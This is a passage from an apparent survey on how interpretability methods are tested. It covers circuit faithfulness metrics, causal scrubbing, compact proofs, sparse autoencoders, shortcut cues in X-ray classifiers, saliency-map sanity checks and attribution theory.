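where L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_circuit is the loss when only the circuit works normally, and L_none is the loss when the circuit is disabled too. If these are 3.0, 3.5 and 8.0, the circuit recovers 4.5/5, or 90%.

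The best-known circuit in a language model is for indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for this task and measured the difference between its output scores for the right and wrong names. The circuit's average difference was 87% of the full model's.

An average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on each of four prompts, while the circuit's differences are 9, −1, 6 and 2. The circuit's average is also 4, so it recovers 100%, but it doesn't match the model on any prompt, and on the second it scores the wrong name higher. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the real circuit reproduced the model's behavior fairly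 well on average, but not on many individual prompts.

They also repeated the test with small changes to the procedure.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace individual connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use activity from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more sentences to calculate the average activity | Higher |
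| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

The last change matters because the full model's difference is sometimes close to zero. If it is 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.5, that prompt scores 500%. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that reduce support for the right answer, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues measured, but the excess is still an error in the account of the model.

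Some of these choices have no correct option, even when the true circuit is known. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers whose weights other researchers had compiled from written programs. One calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its activity with that from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task. All three search methods that Miller and colleagues tested found the circuit perfectly when the methods and the reference circuit used the same kind of replacement.

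The fraction of a network's performance that a circuit recovers means little without the exact task and procedure. It also doesn't show whether the circuit is small, since the whole network always recovers 100%, and several different circuits may score equally well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* adds statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behavior, whether that behavior is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. It examines six published circuits. The ones people had built into a model came close to the ideal, while the ones discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. The MIB benchmark scores circuits of many sizes, and one of its two measures penalises a circuit for doing better than the full model as well as for doing worse.

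### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can recover performance even if researchers are wrong about what its parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test both the list of parts and the role claimed for each. If a component is supposed to compute a particular value, its activity should be interchangeable between any two inputs for which that value is the same.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to decide whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and the third is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test may replace A's activity with its activity for (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. It may replace anything related to the third number with activity from a random input. The test works backwards from the output and makes all the allowed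 replacements at once. If A actually passes on more than a yes or no, and later layers use the extra information, the replacements will damage performance.

Redwood Research applied this method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They first claimed that three attention heads supply the important information. Two of the heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Two further claims described how the heads do this. On a scale where the intact network scores 100% and randomly shuffled labels give 0%, the first claim scored 88% when combined with one of the further claims, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. The score fell because a more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements, which gives it more ways to fail.

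The other test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier, an induction head helps the model predict "Sally" after the next "Aunt". The simplest account of how the heads do this in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, letting more information through from the first layer, and treating three first-layer heads separately. Some of the increase came from a better description of the mechanism, but some came from claiming less, because each extra route for information reduces the number of replacements the test can make.

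Redwood Research acknowledges that false hypotheses can pass the test. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a component detects. It can also overrate a hypothesis that ignores a correlation between two parts of a network. For example, if two parts add the same random error to the output, each with a variance of 1, their combined error has a variance of 4. Replacing the parts independently breaks the correlation and lowers the variance to 2, so the altered network may perform better than it should.

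One of the method's inventors later admitted not knowing how to interpret percentages like these, and wrote that the results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. This researcher thinks nobody has yet produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy network, and that researchers should instead judge explanations by whether they help with practical tasks. Usefulness is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't measure how much of a network's performance an explanation covers. Another researcher replied that the account of modular addition had held up well under causal scrubbing, so a low score isn't inevitable.

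### Turning an explanation into a proof

All these tests use a sample of replacements, so errors can cancel, whereas a proof must allow for the worst case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used accounts of a network's mechanism to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it performs well without checking every input. A better explanation should therefore allow a shorter proof, or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length.

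"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention layer with a single head and no other hidden layers. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

The head pays more attention to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and then copies the attended numbers to the output. For the sequence 10, 50, 20, 49, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and almost all the rest to 49, so 50 gets the highest output score. Copying is unreliable only for the smallest numbers, which matters in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

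A proof in this framework consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a theorem that the result is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. The number of arithmetic operations in the calculation measures the proof's length. Unlike the generalization bounds for trained classifiers, these bounds cover every possible input, so they don't depend on a random sample.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy, average |
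|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic: separate the network's paths | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic: use the whole account | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the trick described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first proof requires no understanding of how the network works. The cubic proof relies on the network's output being a sum of contributions from a few paths, including one through the attention head and one that bypasses it. The proof can therefore certify many sequences by checking simpler ones. To certify 12, 40, 7, 25, for example, it is enough to check sequences made from the largest number, the last number and one of the others: 40, 25 and 12, or 40, 25 and 7. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

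In the sub-cubic proofs, Gross and colleagues avoid checking even the cubic list of cases. Because attention depends mainly on the size of a number, they can group all numbers well below the largest and assume that each sequence contains the most harmful of them. They also replace large tables of weights with simpler approximations and assume the approximation errors do as much damage as possible. They tried 100 variants of this kind, bringing the total to 102 proof strategies.

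Some variants proved almost nothing until Gross and colleagues found better ways to combine worst cases. Suppose an output score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number. The parts are 0 and 10 for one value of the number, and 10 and 0 for the other. The sum is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0. One remedy is to move the second part's average for each value of the number into the first part before finding the lowest values, which here gives the correct minimum of 10. Using this remedy in the sub-cubic proof raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

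The networks hardly ever fail, so the gap between 70.2% and 99.92% reflects weaknesses in the account and the proof methods. An ordinary ablation test would not have revealed this gap. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero, which is harmless according to their account, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

The same study also tested whether a more faithful account gives a tighter bound. In this account, a single direction in the weights, representing a number's size, determines how much attention the number gets. That direction was about 600 times as strong as the next strongest in these networks. Where it was even more dominant, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds, although in the clearest case this explained only 41% of the variation between networks. These results support the idea that more faithful accounts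 give tighter bounds, but they come from one easy task.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. A network deviates in many small ways from any neat description of it. A hundred errors of 0.01 add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random, but to 1 if they all have the same sign, and a proof must allow for the larger total unless that case can be ruled out. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

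One response is to give up certainty. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this project, proposes explanations that treat unexplained errors as unrelated unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise. ARC scores an explanation by adding how surprising the explanation is to how surprising the network's behavior still is given that explanation. Treating errors as unrelated avoids the worst case, but a correlation that nobody noticed could make the explanation wrong.

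*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any account of a mechanism, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. Wu and colleagues have since extended the approach to networks that learn group operations, which include modular addition. They found that a more detailed account gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) take a related approach, using verification software to find circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs, or for a continuous range of replacement values. Such a guarantee rules out cancelling errors within the region, but not outside it.

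### Sparse autoencoders and language models

Language models have no neat list of frequencies to look for. Their units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually describe the activity with an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. It turns a layer's activity h into a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from the list:

f = φ(W_enc·h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec.

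The W's and b's are learned weights, and φ is a function such as the ReLU. The autoencoder is trained to make ĥ close to h while using few features at a time. A related tool, the transcoder, is trained to predict a layer's output from its input. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Sensible labels are weak evidence on their own, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also find features that people can label.

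Researchers measure what the description leaves out by inserting ĥ into the model in place of h and calculating the recovered fraction. Even when this fraction is very high, the model can perform much worse. Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the scaling law gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97. If disabling the layer raised the loss to 10, a reconstruction that recovered 99% would give a loss of about 2.05, which the same formula predicts for a model trained with about a tenth of Chinchilla's compute. The baseline of 10 is invented, but the size of the drop in performance is realistic. OpenAI reported in 2024 that inserting the reconstructions of an autoencoder with 16 million features made GPT-4 perform like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

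Removing what the autoencoder fails to rebuild raises the model's loss. If that part were only noise, removing it should do no harm, as in the modular-addition network. The higher loss shows that either the missing part includes information the model uses or the reconstruction errors disrupt later layers. In both cases, the features don't explain the final gain in performance that separates a leading model from one trained with much less compute.

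*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to build compact proofs for language models automatically. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared list of features. If it reconstructed every layer well and its features acted independently, a general method could turn it into a proof, so nobody would need to write a new proof for each model. But features interact. If one feature adds 3 to a ReLU unit's input and another subtracts 2, the unit outputs 1, whereas applying the ReLU to each feature separately and adding the results gives 3 + 0 = 3. The proof must also account for the possibility that each layer magnifies the errors of earlier ones. If every layer can triple an error, an error of 0.01 can grow to about 590 after ten layers.

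For a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the resulting bound was vacuous for the whole model but not for some single layers. The recovered fraction fell from an average above 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last. The crosscoder had only 1,536 features, so a larger one might do better. Training it to reduce interactions simplified its description. After this training, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit in the second layer preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

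Average loss on normal text also doesn't measure whether a description holds up when the text changes. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compared the 20 most active features before and after small changes in wording. It used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Replacing one word with a synonym gave an average index of 0.37 over the layers for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, so only about 11 of the 20 features stayed. When another model rephrased the sentence, the average was 0.13, or about 5 features. The autoencoder for the larger Gemma 2 model was steadier, averaging 0.78 for synonyms and 0.54 for rephrasing.

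Some of the instability in the features may faithfully reflect GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction for the next token after 21% of the synonym replacements. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the gap between the real activity and the autoencoder's reconstruction. They used verification software to prove an upper limit on the gap for all inputs in a small region around each sentence, and searched for inputs with large gaps to get a lower limit. Both limits rose in later layers, so the increase isn't only due to proofs that overestimate the gap. Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders with the upper limit as part of its loss cut that limit by about 90%, while using fewer features at a time. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a change in wording.

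The MIB benchmark compares interpretability methods on known tasks. The best methods for finding circuits either used gradients to estimate the effect of each connection or learned by training which connections to disable. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the model's ordinary units at locating a variable that the model should be computing, such as the position of the right answer. This removes one reason to think that the features are the natural parts of the model, though they could still help discover unexpected mechanisms.

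Another option is to train a model that is easier to reverse-engineer. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers published work on transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. For simple hand-designed tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, they removed every part that the task didn't need and found small circuits that people could follow from input to output. For a given size, however, sparser models were less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits explain how the sparse models perform these tasks, but an ordinary model with the same accuracy may use a different mechanism.

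## Whether attribution methods find the cues a network relies on

Input attribution scores each part of an input by its importance to the output. It takes much less effort than reverse-engineering, which has worked best on small networks and simple tasks, and it works on almost any network. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, a picture in which the most important pixels are brightest. Several accurate classifiers have turned out to rely on cues they were not supposed to use, so people use these maps to check where a network's accuracy comes from.

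### High accuracy from unintended cues

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

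Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%), so the hospital alone was a strong clue. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking images by hospital alone therefore places a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it with probability 0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 0.73. Both images come from the same hospital about 25% of the time, and a guess is then right half the time. This gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a ranking that ignored the images. Within each hospital, where this clue is useless, the network's AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

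A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two places. Its saliency maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the picture. But cropping out the tokens would not have removed the cue, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

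The second network shows that the information was available, but the pneumonia network might not have used it. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
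|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on X-rays from the two hospitals and the worse they did on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern was the same whichever of the two hospitals had more pneumonia. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. It came from retraining the networks and did not require a saliency map.

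*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) made more use of saliency maps. DeGrave and colleagues copied the design of published COVID-19 detectors, whose training images with and without the disease came from different sources, so any systematic difference between the sources separated the two classes perfectly. They trained networks on one dataset and tested them on another, then swapped the two. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Simpler models had the same problem.

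The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image's edges, the shoulders and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. To test the markers' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the patient without the disease, but fell only from 99.99% to 98.7% for the patient with it, so other cues were still enough to keep that estimate high. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

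A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found differences in patient positioning in both datasets, so even an AUC of 0.70 or 0.76 may partly reflect cues that have no medical meaning. Similarly, Zech and colleagues note that a network might detect a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. Such a network could do well in every hospital and still miss patients who have not yet been treated.

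The most famous unintended cue was found in a classifier that was not a neural network, but an older type that summarises local image patterns statistically. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The classifier's average precision at finding horses in a standard set of photographs was 80.45%, almost the same as a neural network's 81.60%. But its saliency maps were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse in one of these photographs after Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag, and it detected a horse in a picture of a sports car after they added the tag. They expect the classifier to fail on horses outside this dataset. The test images had the tag too, so test accuracy could not reveal the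 problem, and nobody noticed it for almost a decade.

Erasing the tag hardly affected the neural network, which had learned a different shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues automatically grouped its saliency maps and found that, for some aeroplane pictures, the network relied on the padding that programmers had added to make the images square. People who had inspected the maps by eye had missed this.

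Some cues, such as the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, have no particular location in the image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that these two properties can reveal an X-ray's source and so act as shortcuts. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that COVID-19 networks still learned source-specific cues after the researchers had cropped the images to the lungs and removed several other known differences. A saliency map for such a network could highlight only the lungs, where a doctor would want it to.

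### How attribution methods assign credit

The simplest method takes the gradient of the output f with respect to each input feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how much a tiny change in that feature changes the output. It fails when the output has levelled off. If f(x) = min(x, 1) and x = 3, the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input.

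Integrated gradients avoids the problem by comparing the input x with a baseline x̄ that represents missing information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

creditᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα.

In the example with min(x, 1) and a baseline of 0, x receives a credit of 1, which is the whole change in the output. DeGrave and colleagues used a version that averages over many baselines, because the choice of a single baseline can be arbitrary and still affect the map.

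Shapley values, which SAGE uses to divide a network's predictive power, can also divide a single output. An example from Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, makes the calculation short. The function is f(a, b) = a·b, the baseline is (2, 2) and the input is (3, 5). There are four combinations of baseline and actual values:

- neither feature has its actual value: 2 × 2 = 4
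- only a has its actual value: 3 × 2 = 6
- only b has its actual value: 2 × 5 = 10
- both have their actual values: 3 × 5 = 15

Changing a first adds 6 − 4 = 2, and changing it after b adds 15 − 10 = 5. The Shapley value of a is the average, 3.5. Changing b first adds 10 − 4 = 6, and changing it after a adds 15 − 6 = 9, so its Shapley value is 7.5. The two values sum to 11, the whole change from 4 to 15. The table compares the methods on this input and on a second one in which only b is different.

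| Method | a, for input (3, 5) | b, for input (3, 5) | a, for input (3, 100) | b, for input (3, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 3 | 100 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | 15 | 15 | 300 | 300 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | 7.5 | 51 | 245 |
| Shapley values | 3.5 | 7.5 | 51 | 245 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different results. For a²·b, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients assigns two thirds of the credit to a, while Shapley values assign half to each feature. Shapley values also take a lot of computation to calculate exactly, since n features have 2ⁿ subsets and a small photograph has tens of thousands of pixels. Programs therefore estimate them from a sample of subsets or treat groups of pixels as single features.

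Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that the credit for a jumps from 3.5 to 51 although a is 3 both times. They propose using an average causal effect instead, which is the average output over all values of b with a set to 3, minus the average output over all values of both. If a is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4 and b anywhere from 0 to 100, this gives 3 × 50 − 2 × 50 = 50 for both inputs. But the higher credit isn't clearly a mistake. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100, so a matters more for the second input. The credit measures the effect of a for a particular input, while the average causal effect measures it for inputs in general.

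Two other methods are important in the tests. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the backward pass, which produces sharp, attractive pictures. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map.

### Randomizing the weights and labels

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the network. A simple edge detector, for example, can trace the outline of a bird without using any trained weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether saliency maps change when the network does. They progressively replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals.

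| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Map hardly changes, even when all the weights are random |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Positive and negative scores are scrambled, but the outline of the object remains |

The outline remains because both of these methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the weights are, and only the digit can appear bright in the map. The rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. It stayed much higher when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the scores' signs, as in many published maps.

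In a second test, they trained one network on the true labels and another on shuffled labels, until the second also classified more than 95% of its training images correctly. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed between the two networks. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit for the network with shuffled labels. This result is harder to interpret because a network also needs information from the digit to memorize a shuffled label, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct for both networks.

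In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise a similar objection to the test with random weights. A standard photograph has one object in the middle, and even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object. The maps for the trained and untrained networks would then look alike because of the task, whichever attribution method produced them. The task is a confounder because it affects both the trained network and the images used to compare the maps.

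They designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from an untrained network's map. In one task, each picture contained two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network but highlighted both objects for an untrained one. The plain gradient did the same, so on these tasks the test gives no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

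Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye on a few examples. Their results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the trained network, but they don't show that the method is reliable on ordinary photographs. There, its maps for a trained network and a random one were nearly the same, so they reveal little about what the network learned. Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method, because any map that depends on the weights will pass, even one that highlights the wrong pixels.

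### Deleting pixels and retraining

A more demanding test is to delete the pixels that a method ranks highest and see whether accuracy falls. But accuracy might fall simply because the altered images are unlike any in the training set, so Hooker and colleagues (2019) deleted pixels from the training images as well and trained a new network. For each method, they replaced a chosen share of each image's pixels, highest-ranked first, with the average colour. They then compared the new network's accuracy with that of a network trained after random deletion. If a method finds the important pixels, deleting them should reduce accuracy more than deleting random ones.

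On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 retrained with 90% of the pixels deleted at random still classified about 64% of new images correctly, compared with about 77% for the original network. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion at finding pixels whose removal hurt accuracy. Two methods that calculate maps for many noisy copies of an image did much better. One averages the squared scores across the maps, and the other takes their variance.

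The main objection is that the retrained network may rely on different cues from the original. Like a network retrained without one of two identical columns of data, it may do just as well with another cue, so a map that correctly highlights the original network's cue can fail the test. Deletion can also add information, because if a method deletes a bird-shaped patch, the new network can learn the class from the shape of the hole. The test therefore measures whether a method finds information that the rest of the image can't replace. That information is relevant to performance, but it can differ from the information one trained network uses.

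### Planting a cue

Both objections disappear if researchers know in advance which cue the network uses. Yilun Zhou and colleagues (2022) arranged this by changing the dataset. Suppose they label bird photographs "left" or "right" by tossing a coin, then add a small mark to every photograph labelled "left". Nothing else in the pictures predicts the label, so a network that ignores the mark would average no more than 50% accuracy on new photographs. If a network reaches 95%, it must be using the mark, and a good attribution method should give the mark most of the credit.

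They applied this idea to saliency maps, to attention scores in text classifiers and to models that select a passage of text as the reason for their answer. All three had deficiencies, and saliency maps often failed to concentrate on the region with the planted cue. But a planted cue doesn't always determine the correct map. In the example with the mark, a network might detect "right" by the absence of the mark, and then it is unclear which pixels should be bright. Planted cues are also simpler than most natural ones, so a method that passes might still fail on real data.

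In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who don't already suspect a particular cue. They planted artifacts in medical images and photographs of dogs, trained networks on them, and confirmed that the networks relied on the artifacts. They then measured how well three kinds of explanation revealed this reliance: input attribution, scores for human concepts, and rankings of training examples. None was effective when the user did not know what to look for. The explanations did worst on artifacts that are hard to see in a map, such as a blurred background. Some input attribution maps also seemed to show reliance on an artifact in networks that did not use it.

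The copyright tag and the aeroplane padding are counterexamples, because saliency maps revealed both to people who weren't looking for them. But each has a fixed place in the picture, and maps show that kind of cue best. Published successes are also a biased sample, because cues that everyone missed go unreported.

Studies with users are not encouraging either. Leavitt and Morcos describe one in which saliency maps did not improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about pictures, and another in which maps helped people only slightly to predict a network's output for new images.

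### A theorem about what attributions can reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if its credits for the sum of two models equal the sums of its credits for each model.

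Suppose someone sees the credits for one input and wants to know whether slightly raising feature j would raise the output. For integrated gradients, or Shapley values with a fixed baseline, a short argument shows why the credits may not help:

1. Take any model f, and a function h that depends only on feature j and is zero at both the baseline and the input.
2. Features that h does not use get no credit for it. By completeness, the credits for h add up to 0 − 0 = 0, so feature j gets none either.
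3. By linearity, the model f + h has exactly the same credits as f.
4. But h can slope steeply up or down at the input, so f + h can respond to a small change in the opposite direction from f.

For example, let f(x) = x and h(x) = 3x(2 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Both f and f + h have an output of 2, and x receives a credit of 2 in each. Raising x to 2.1 raises the output of f to 2.1 but lowers the output of f + h to 1.47. A credit of 2 therefore doesn't show whether raising x will raise the output.

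Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a test that decides between two hypotheses about a model. If the class of models is rich enough, a test based only on the credits can do no better than random guessing in the worst case. If it detects 80% of the models that have some behavior, it also gives a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some models without that behavior. They apply this result to predicting the effect of small changes, finding spurious features, and advising people how to change a decision about them.

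Like the theorem by Gastpar and colleagues about generalization bounds, this is a worst-case result. It requires the class to include models like f + h, which neural networks can easily represent but which training might rarely produce. It doesn't apply to linear models, where no such h exists and the credits determine each feature's effect exactly. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete and gives the right answer for very small changes. And it limits only what people can learn from the credits, so someone who can run the model can still change the feature and observe the result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing this repeatedly once the question is specific enough, and found that it can work better than elaborate attribution methods. Swapping the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays was such an experiment.

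### Networks that calculate their output from the map

Another response is to change the network instead of the explanation method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a vision transformer that scores each image patch itself. When the researchers randomized its weights, the new score maps had a low rank correlation with the originals. The scores therefore pass the test by Adebayo and colleagues, which the plain gradient also passes.

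Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, go further with a design called PiNet. The network first calculates a coefficient πᵢ for every pixel xᵢ, and its output is a weighted sum,

output = c + s · Σ πᵢ(x)·xᵢ,

where c and s are learned constants. The coefficients form the saliency map. Unlike an ordinary map, which someone calculates afterwards, this one is a step in producing the output, so it can't be unrelated to it.

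Lobet and Chiaromonte tested PiNets on artificial pictures of squares, circles and triangles. The task was to decide whether a picture contained a triangle. They scored each map by multiplying the share of triangle pixels it highlighted by the share of other pixels it left dark. A map that highlights pixels at random can average at most 0.25. One version of PiNet classified the pictures accurately, yet its maps scored little better than chance. The last part of that network, which turned its internal features into coefficients, did not preserve their position in the picture, so the network could compute its answer early and then spread it over arbitrary pixels. The sum still accounted exactly for the output, but it was useless for locating the triangle.

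Versions that preserved position produced much better maps. They clearly beat Grad-CAM when both methods' raw scores were used. When the cut-off between bright and dark pixels was tuned, PiNets matched Grad-CAM only with additional measures, such as averaging several networks or penalising maps that changed when the network was given only the highlighted pixels. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary network. Providing the correct maps for 25 training pictures (3%) improved the maps substantially without lowering accuracy.

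They also tried the design on satellite photographs of floods. A PiNet learned from only the total flooded and dry areas in each photograph, while a comparison network learned from a label for every pixel. The score in the table is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Network | Learned from | Score for water | Score for dry land |
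|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison network | A label for every pixel | 0.332 | 0.814 |
| PiNet | Total areas only | 0.256 | 0.819 |

The PiNet's maps are therefore nearly as good as those of a network that had much more detailed training. This is better evidence than the results on artificial pictures. However, measuring an area favours accurate maps more than classification does, because the network has to count pixels to get the area right.

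Even with more accurate maps, this design could miss shortcuts because each coefficient depends on the whole image. A PiNet trained on the pneumonia X-rays could detect the metal token in the corner and then give large coefficients to the lungs. Its output would be an exact sum over lung pixels, and its map would look medically sensible, but the token would still decide the diagnosis. Lobet and Chiaromonte illustrate this problem with a network that uses a nearby litter box to help detect a cat. Their remedy is to run the network again on only the highlighted pixels. If the token was responsible, removing it should change both the map and the diagnosis.

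## Explanations of random networks and rival explanations

If a method's explanation describes what a network learned, the method should not find an equally good explanation in a network that has learned nothing. A null test checks this by applying the whole method to a network of the same design with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps this way, and other researchers have since tested methods that study a network's internal activity.

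### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual 5% threshold, about one test in twenty gives a positive result on pure noise.

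*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake with a BERT language model whose weights are all random. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the analysis found the main directions in which the activity varied and tested whether each one correlated with whether the reviews were positive or negative. Some correlations passed the 5% significance threshold. In 200 such tests, about ten would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 200 tests it would be 0.025%. A correction of this kind removes the false findings.

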